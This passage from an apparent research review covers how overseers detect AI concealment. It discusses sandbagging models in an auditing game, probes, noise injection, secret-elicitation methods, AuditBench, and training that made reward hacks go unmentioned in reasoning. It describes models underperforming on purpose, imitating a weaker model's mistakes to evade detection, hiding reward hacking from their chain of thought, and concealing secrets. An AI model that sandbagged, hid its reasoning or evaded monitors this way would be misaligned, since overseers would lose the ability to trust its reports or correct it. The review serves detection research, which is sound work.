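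When someone instructs an agent to hide a trace, the overseer can often read the instruction, and the agent may carry it out badly. For example, the stronger secrecy instruction in *Can You Keep a Secret?* made models avoid a subject so thoroughly that the avoidance itself became a trace.

An agent may also adapt through its own planning. It must recognize that someone is checking, work out which trace matters, and control that trace. The planning may appear in the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), unless the agent can control that too.

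OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this kind of control and how well models perform without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Models that predict text better before this training, and models with certain changes to their architecture, can do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects these abilities to make models harder to monitor through their reasoning as models become more capable.

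A developer may discover late that a model can control its reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, but the benchmark that measures it did not exist when Google released the model. A high score shows that a model can control its reasoning when asked, but it isn't evidence that the model hides anything unasked.

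Training can weaken a trace even if the model has no strategy for hiding it. Penalizing responses that contain the trace makes them rarer, whether or not the model represents what it is doing as concealment. The overseer will then find no instruction to hide the trace, and perhaps no planning either. The UK AI Security Institute built its test of detection methods around models of this kind.

### The auditing game

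*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest that the institute ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, of which two sandbagged and three were benign. The team also chose the tests, which covered reasoning, programming, science questions, computer security challenges and tic-tac-toe.

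Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when its input contained a password, which proved that it had the ability. The benign models could score no more than five points below the models the red team had started from, but they were allowed to have odd habits.

A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be benign, but not with the other four. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every benign one. A referee also had to rate the evidence behind each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

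In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In phase two, it had another 80 and could also train the models. The team got no feedback on its performance between the phases. The table shows the team's overall estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
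|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Sandbagged on security challenges only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look larger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The blue team was therefore right about one model of five in phase one and two of five in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict in phase one was partly luck, because the team was more suspicious of Oak on the reasoning questions (92%), where Oak was not sandbagging, than on the security challenges (75%), where it was.

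The scores alone don't prove much, and how each method failed is more informative. Coin tosses would get at most one of the five models right about 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. Calling all five benign would have got three right. Taylor and colleagues say that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate detection rates. They also suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities because a win required at least 90%.

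### Why imitation defeated the black-box methods

When Cedar sandbagged, it imitated Llama-3.1-8B, so its wrong answers resembled the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. One question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list that included five trombones. Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password and 8 without it, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 6. Both wrong answers look like ordinary counting mistakes. The blue team read Cedar's transcripts by hand and with AI agents and found nothing suspicious.

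The team relied most on changing the prompt, expecting a sandbagging model to improve much more than a benign one. It tried 16 system prompts as well as worked examples. Some of the prompts, such as Bible verses, should have made no difference to an honest model. But benign models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, even when given unrelated text, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than Yew and the trusted small model. Attempts to make the models incriminate themselves also failed.

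The same kinds of methods had worked better in the trial game, where the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no benign model. The model it caught had been trained on examples of a model following instructions to underperform, and sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes.

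Cedar shows how closely a trained model's visible answers can approach the zero-information limit. Cedar may not have reached that limit, since another method might have found a difference that this team missed.

### False alarms from harmless habits

Baobab's double negatives and Maple's switches between Greek, Chinese and Arabic made honest work look strange, though they had nothing to do with hiding an ability. One AI agent that analyzed Baobab's transcripts took an accuracy of 49.9% as a sign that the model was aiming for an unremarkable score. It also called nonsensical arithmetic deliberate sabotage.

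Yew is the most instructive false alarm because it was a copy of the trusted small model, to which the red team had added layers that only increased its parameter count. The blue team also had the original, labeled as trustworthy, but gave the unknown copy a 95% probability of sandbagging. It had expected a larger model to be more capable, so it treated ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as suspicious.

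An overseer who flags anything unusual would make the same mistake with many real agents. The red team had kept the likelihood ratio for these oddities close to 1.

### The mixed record of internal probes

The blue team also used probes, simple classifiers that score a model's internal activity as honest or deceptive. It trained them on true and false statements that each model read after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. These scores were the best evidence against Cedar in phase one, but the team did not trust them enough to act on them. Analysis after the game showed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password, and that the drop did not depend only on whether its answers were right.

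There were good reasons to doubt the probes. In tic-tac-toe, they indicated more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. In Baobab and Oak, double negatives and repeated answer options triggered the probes. The team could see that these habits were responsible but had no clean way to subtract their effect. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of harmless conversations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

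The team did check whether its probes worked, by telling each model to underperform and seeing whether the probe scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team disregarded Oak's probes. Later analysis confirmed that those probes could not detect Oak's sandbagging.

The rules did not allow the red team to train its models against probes. Earlier work cited by Taylor and colleagues shows that such training can defeat probes, so a probe that the developer kept out of training is more trustworthy than one used as a training signal.

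### What one correct demonstration did

In phase two, the blue team picked a question that a model had struggled with, trained the model on a single correct answer written by a stronger model, and gave it the whole test again. Cedar improved sharply on the tests where it had sandbagged, and always scored higher than it had with its password. The team ran out of time before it could try this on the security challenges. When the researchers tried it later, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

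That figure exaggerates how much Oak had been hiding, since the password raised its score by only 13 points. Benign models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it, and the trusted small model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. Most models scored almost perfectly in tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the moves in the demonstration.

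The method therefore removed underperformance in both sandbagging models, but it could not reliably identify which models had been sandbagging. Removal may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it for tests of dangerous abilities. An overseer who must decide whether a model was concealing something needs more evidence than an improved score.

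Demonstrations from one test did not always help on another. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on the security challenges and 41 in tic-tac-toe. But Oak, which sandbagged on a single test, gained almost nothing on that test from demonstrations of other tasks. For open-ended work such as research, an overseer may have no correct answer to demonstrate. Reinforcement learning could replace the demonstration, but only if someone can judge the results reliably.

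### Is directly trained concealment a fair test?

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform under fixed conditions. A model that began to sandbag without such training might have to decide when to underperform, on which tasks and by how much, and it might do so in reasoning that an overseer could read. It might also represent its behavior as deception more clearly than a model trained to underperform automatically, which would give probes more to detect. On this view, the game makes detection look harder than it would be in practice.

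The trial game supports the objection weakly, since the model trained on examples of instructed underperformance was easier to catch. So does an experiment done after the main game. The researchers added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt underperformance, and divided the best accuracy under noise by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where the trained models sandbagged and 1.04 on tests where they performed well. In models that had only been instructed to sandbag, it had typically been about 2. However, neither comparison includes a model that began to conceal its ability without being prompted or trained to.

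Taylor and colleagues accept much of the objection and call their assumption probably too cautious for current models. They defend it as a fair representation of a developer who sets out to deceive evaluators, and of future models that may not need written reasoning to sandbag. They also point out that concealment a model develops on its own could be harder to deal with in other ways. A model that recognizes training could perform well during it and underperform elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, it could avoid good answers so consistently that training has none to reward. The game may therefore make concealed abilities look harder to find, and easier to remove, than they really are.

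### When training acts on the written reasoning

Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning may teach the model to stop mentioning a shortcut rather than to stop taking it. In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

During the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, measured by the frequency of words related to reward hacking. But features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

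The 61% drop is in words, not in the number of hacks the model disclosed. If hacks grew by the same 26% as their signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the change was therefore an increase in silent hacks, though the model apparently also used fewer telltale words when it disclosed a hack.

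Models often change in several ways during training, so something other than the pressure on the reasoning might have been responsible. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run. This makes the direct pressure the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

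A general-purpose training penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models with a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original output. The models still learned to cheat, but they wrote in their reasoning that they were really solving the problem. One plausible explanation is that an open plan to cheat would have differed much more from the original model's writing than an ordinary-looking solution did.

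Using an agent's reasoning as a training signal can also have benefits. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, found that a second model could detect reward hacking far better from an agent's reasoning than from its actions and outputs alone. Adding this monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimization was light. But the monitor still loses some of its independence as a check, because the agent learns from it during training.

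Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, measured as mutual information. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has none to adapt to. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. However, an invented justification may predict an answer as well as the real cause does, so an overseer would still need tests with known secrets to find out whether the recovered reasoning is honest.

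### Do larger models leak more or conceal better?

Studies of larger and more capable models measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results may not conflict. Fairoze and colleagues write that more capable models leak more. Ashok and colleagues found that concealment became harder to detect as models grew, while Cooney and colleagues found instructed lies easier to detect in more capable models.

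| | Fairoze and colleagues | Ashok and colleagues | Cooney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the secret number? | Is the model concealing anything? | Is the model lying? |
| Evidence | Mostly lists of numbers | Unrelated short stories | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions |
| Decoder | Trained for each model | One small text classifier, trained on the same or other models | Trained for each model |
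| What the observer knows in advance | That there is a secret, and how many digits it has | Neither the subject nor whether there is one | Examples of true and false answers |
| Reported trend | More leakage with capability | Harder to detect with size, if an instruction causes the concealment | Easier to detect with capability |

The claim about leakage has the weakest support. Fairoze and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.81 between their eight models' ratings on a public leaderboard and how varied the digits in their output were. Less varied output may make a secret easier to recover, but it is not itself leakage. The correlation also loses statistical significance if either Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is left out, and the researchers call it only suggestive.

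Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is an exception in the study's own results. It is a lighter model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet decoders recovered the first digit of its eight-digit secrets 93% of the time. The developers of these models do not publish their sizes, so the study cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

Ashok and colleagues did vary size directly, but their classifier had a harder task than the decoders in the main number experiments. Those decoders never had to decide whether a secret was present, because every context contained one. The secret was also a specific value that the model had to avoid, and the observer could request the kind of output that would reveal the avoidance. A short story about something else doesn't give the observer that opportunity.

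Both trends could be real. A model that follows instructions more precisely might avoid a forbidden number more consistently, which makes the number easier to recover from a list. The same precision might let it keep a subject out of conversation without disturbing the rest of its writing. To test this, researchers would have to give the same secrets to models that differ in size but have the same training. They would then have to use the same output to try to determine both whether there is a secret and what it is.

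## Checking an inference before acting on it

A method can separate concealing models from honest ones in an experiment without detecting concealment. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to sandbag by failing math problems whenever the prompt indicated that an audit was under way. A probe of the models' internal activity perfectly distinguished one of them from the original model. But the probe also flagged 99% of the answers from models that the team had trained in a similar way without any sandbagging, which showed that it had learned to recognize retraining.

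### Test models, baselines and thresholds

To score a method, researchers need a test model with a known secret and must confirm that it is concealing something during the test itself. Soopal and colleagues ran their detectors on eight more models, which lost 40 to 84.5 percentage points of accuracy when told of an audit. They later found that this happened only under the instructions they had used to build the models. Under the slightly different instructions in the detector tests, telling the models about an audit changed their accuracy by 10 points at most. Because there was no sandbagging to detect in those tests, the detectors' scores were no evidence about it.

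To fix the faulty probe, Soopal and colleagues trained new probes to tell a sandbagging model from a matched baseline, a harmless model with the same kind of training. Within one pair of models this worked almost perfectly, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.5%. But the probes also had to meet a standard, set in advance, for working on other models. On at least four of five training runs not used to train it, a probe had to rank a sandbagging example above a harmless one at least 90% of the time and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the harmless examples.

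The probes met this standard in one of the five runs, or two when the team added more varied harmless models. The runs used the same recipe and differed mainly in their random starting points. One of the five models had never learned to sandbag, but excluding it would not make the probes reliable.

Without the rule, the team could have reported the nearly perfect result from a single pair. An overseer who chooses a threshold or measure after seeing the data can be just as selective. If an overseer tries 20 independent measures on an innocent agent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one flags the agent.

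### How traces compare with more direct methods

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared several ways of recovering what a model knows but denies knowing. They made three kinds of test model:

- The word models, based on Gemma 2 9B, learned to give hints about one secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag"). They trained on 300 conversations that never contained the word.
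- The gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, learned from 500 examples, mostly answers that suited only a woman or only a man. No example stated the user's gender, so the models had to work it out.
- The instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, learned from about 43,000 examples to obey an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as to reply in Polish.

The team also trained all the models on examples of refusing to disclose the secret. To check that the models had learned their secrets, the team gave them tasks that required the knowledge. The trained models did far better than the original models and about as well as models that had been given the secret openly.

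In a first draft of the study, the team trained the word and gender models on little besides their secrets. This made the secrets unusually prominent in the models' internal activity and made white-box methods look unrealistically effective on the word models. The team then retrained the models with ten times as much unrelated conversation.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It knew what type of secret to look for and had one guess at the word or the gender. It had five guesses at the instruction, and a judge scored the closest one from 0 to 100 for similarity in meaning. The table shows the results when someone asked the models directly for their secrets.

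| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction (score) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| Also a reply produced with noise in the model's activity | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |
| Also a reply to a prompt with many examples of disclosure | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
| Also readings of internal activity (best method for each secret) | 4.1% | 52.2 | 87.0% |
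| Also the model's continuation of a partly written reply | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| Also text the model wrote in the user's role | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |

The most effective techniques were black-box methods that had the model continue a text instead of answering a question. But they require control over how the conversation is presented to the model, which ordinary chat services do not usually give.

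For the gender models, these methods worked much better than reading ordinary output. The auditor guessed the gender correctly 51.8% of the time, about chance, when it saw only replies to everyday questions where gender seldom mattered. The result was reversed for the word models. No method worked well when someone asked for the word outright, but the auditor named it 42.1% of the time from the hints the model gave in its guessing game. Those hints were meant to help, so they are not an inadvertent trace. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct request without drawing on the secret, which would leave a white-box method little to detect.

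The white-box figures in the table are best cases. The 87.0% for gender came from giving the auditor descriptions of the features active inside the model. On everyday prompts, the same method lowered the auditor's score for the encoded instruction from 23.7 to 19.9. An auditor who did not already know the answer would not know which method to trust.

In a control experiment, the team gave the auditor the same hints as before, along with internal readings from the original model, which had no secret word. Accuracy fell from 42.1% to between 8.9% and 29.9%, depending on the method, because the auditor could not tell that the readings were irrelevant.

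### Auditing without knowing what to look for

Cywiński and colleagues told the auditor what type of secret each model had. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) removed most of that help. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Each behavior appears in four versions, because the models learned it from either sample conversations or invented documents that described it, and then had either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

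An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the team counted a run as a success if any guess described the behavior. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool, also a black-box method, used another model to write many openings for the audited model to continue.

The success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points. An overseer seldom knows how a real model came to conceal something, so usually cannot tell which rate to expect.

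Finding a clue was often easier than interpreting it. In models that faked programming solutions, one white-box tool found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. Another tool altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest. The altered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with no extra tool.

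These rates don't measure false accusations, because every model had a hidden behavior and the investigator knew that. The hidden behavior may also have been weak in some of them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, so an audit that found nothing in the other six might have been partly right.

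### Adding noise to a model's weights

Adding noise to a model's weights is a way to test for sandbagging without any knowledge of the subject. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that small random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse, but might disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before they damage its abilities. They used the ratio mentioned earlier, a model's best accuracy under noise divided by its accuracy without noise. For each test, they tried about 100 noise strengths with each of five random noise patterns and kept the highest ratio.

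The ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and 1.18 to 10.3 for models that sandbagged, mostly because a prompt told them to. A classifier that used only this ratio was 96.2% accurate on models not used in its training. The method also worked in one case where nobody had told the model to do badly. Mistral Large was given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at math. Its ratio was 1.52, compared with 1.08 when the note warned against doing poorly, with a single measurement for each.

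Sandbagging models have higher ratios of best to normal accuracy than honest models partly because they start lower and have more room to improve. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a model that normally gets 90% right cannot have a ratio above 1.11, and a ratio of 10.3 is possible only if normal accuracy is below 10%. An honest model that is equally bad at the test would be a fairer baseline. Keeping the best of about 500 scores also pushes the ratio above 1 by luck.

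Later results are much weaker. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 for their trained sandbagging models, which is within the range that Tice and colleagues measured for honest models. One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, reached 1.25 on two tests, but it often improved almost as much when it was given its password and was not sandbagging. Cywiński and colleagues added noise to internal activity instead of weights, which barely helped their auditor.

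### Which checks the studies made

The table compares the main studies. "Second route" means the investigators confirmed an inference with a different kind of evidence. A dash means the check does not apply, for example because the study trained no detector or set no threshold.

| Study | Known secret | Matched baseline | Held out from training | Threshold set in advance | Second route | Strongest claim |
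|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morales and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | No | Groups of answers differ |
| Wang, Joshi and colleagues (TRACE) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Something is withheld |
| Cacioli (option order) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | Something is withheld, in one small model |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Topics and models | Not always | No | Something is withheld, after an instructed lie |
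| Ashok and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Topics and models | Default | No | Something is withheld, if retraining caused it |
| Tice and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Models | Yes | No | Something is withheld, mostly on instruction |
| Soopal and colleagues (probes) | Yes | Yes | Training runs | Yes | No | None, since the probes failed |
| Taylor and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Models | Yes | Yes, with conflicting results | None reliably |
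| *Can You Keep a Secret?* | Yes | Yes | – | – | No | Which listed candidate it is |
| Fairoze and colleagues (numbers) | Yes | Yes | Some secrets | – | No | Content, if the length is known |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Prompts | – | No | Content, if the type is known |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly | Content, within ten guesses |
| ROME and Hugging Face investigations | No | No | – | No | Yes | Content, for the agents' actions |

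In the experiments that recovered a specific secret, the observer knew its length or type in advance. Methods that work without this information mostly support only the claim that the agent is withholding something, and only for the type of concealment tested. The table leaves out the research on network traffic, which did not test concealment.

In the laboratory studies, researchers already knew the answer and rarely needed a second way to find it. The teams that investigated ROME and the Hugging Face break-in didn't know the answer in advance or how often their methods were wrong, but they could compare one set of records with another. No study in the table measured how often a trace was right and then confirmed what it flagged in independent records, although an overseer would have to do both, in that order.

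### What a positive reading justifies

When concealment is rare, even a fairly good method produces mostly false flags, so the first response to a flag should take little effort and be reversible. An overseer can read the full transcript, run the task again, or search the logs from that period. None of these steps harms an honest agent much, and each can produce evidence that doesn't depend on the original trace.

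Repeating a test helps only if the repeat could contradict the first result. Running the same classifier on the same report again will give the same result, even if it is wrong. The overseer needs to test new output, keep the threshold from the first test, and include some comparison runs in which the agent has nothing to hide. If Soopal and colleagues had only repeated their probe on the same pair of models, it would have kept passing.

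If a trace suggests only that something is missing from a report, the overseer has reason to search for it but not to claim what it is. When a trace points to one listed action, the overseer can look for that action's log entry, much as the firewall alerts led the ROME team to the logged commands.

Logs don't record an ability that a model is only suspected of having, but a developer can often act without confirming the suspicion. The developer can train the model on a correct demonstration, as in the auditing game, or apply the safeguards that the stronger ability would require. Either step wastes some effort if the suspicion is wrong, but neither requires anyone to decide whether the model was deceptive.

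Concluding that an agent is withholding information requires more evidence than suspecting it, particularly if the conclusion would lead a company to withdraw a model or blame the people who built it. A reasonable minimum would be a method with a measured false-positive rate on similar honest agents, and confirmation from a record that the agent could not have altered.

A negative reading justifies even less. Serpa and colleagues tried to extract a protected secret from each of the 363 entries in a model catalog and succeeded with 296. They call the 67 failures "one-way evidence" because another attempt might have worked.

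### The privacy cost

Many of the traces an overseer uses also reveal things about the people an agent works for. Command logs can contain users' files and messages. A list of the sites an agent visited can suggest its user's job or health insurance. To check whether an agent is drawing on information it should have ignored, an overseer might use a classifier like the one Fairoze and colleagues trained to detect memories. The overseer would then also learn the user's secrets.

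The risk grows with the number of users. Fairoze and colleagues point out that a few models serve millions of people, so someone who trains a decoder for one model could apply it to everyone who uses that model. They call this a population-level risk. How well one memory classifier would work across many people is still unknown.

To establish a baseline for honest work, an overseer has to record a lot of it, so most of the data will come from users and agents under no suspicion. False alarms then expose some of them to a closer inspection of their files.

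An overseer can avoid part of this by building baselines and decoders on invented data, as Fairoze and colleagues did in their number experiments. For data from real use, the overseer can start with the least revealing trace that could answer the question. A token count or the time of a connection reveals less than a transcript, though neither is harmless, since the length of hidden reasoning can reveal a secret. The overseer can keep full transcripts and command logs closed until a flag justifies opening them, record who opens them, and set a date for deleting them. Access to a trained decoder needs the same control as access to the data, because anyone with the decoder can extract private facts from text that looks harmless.
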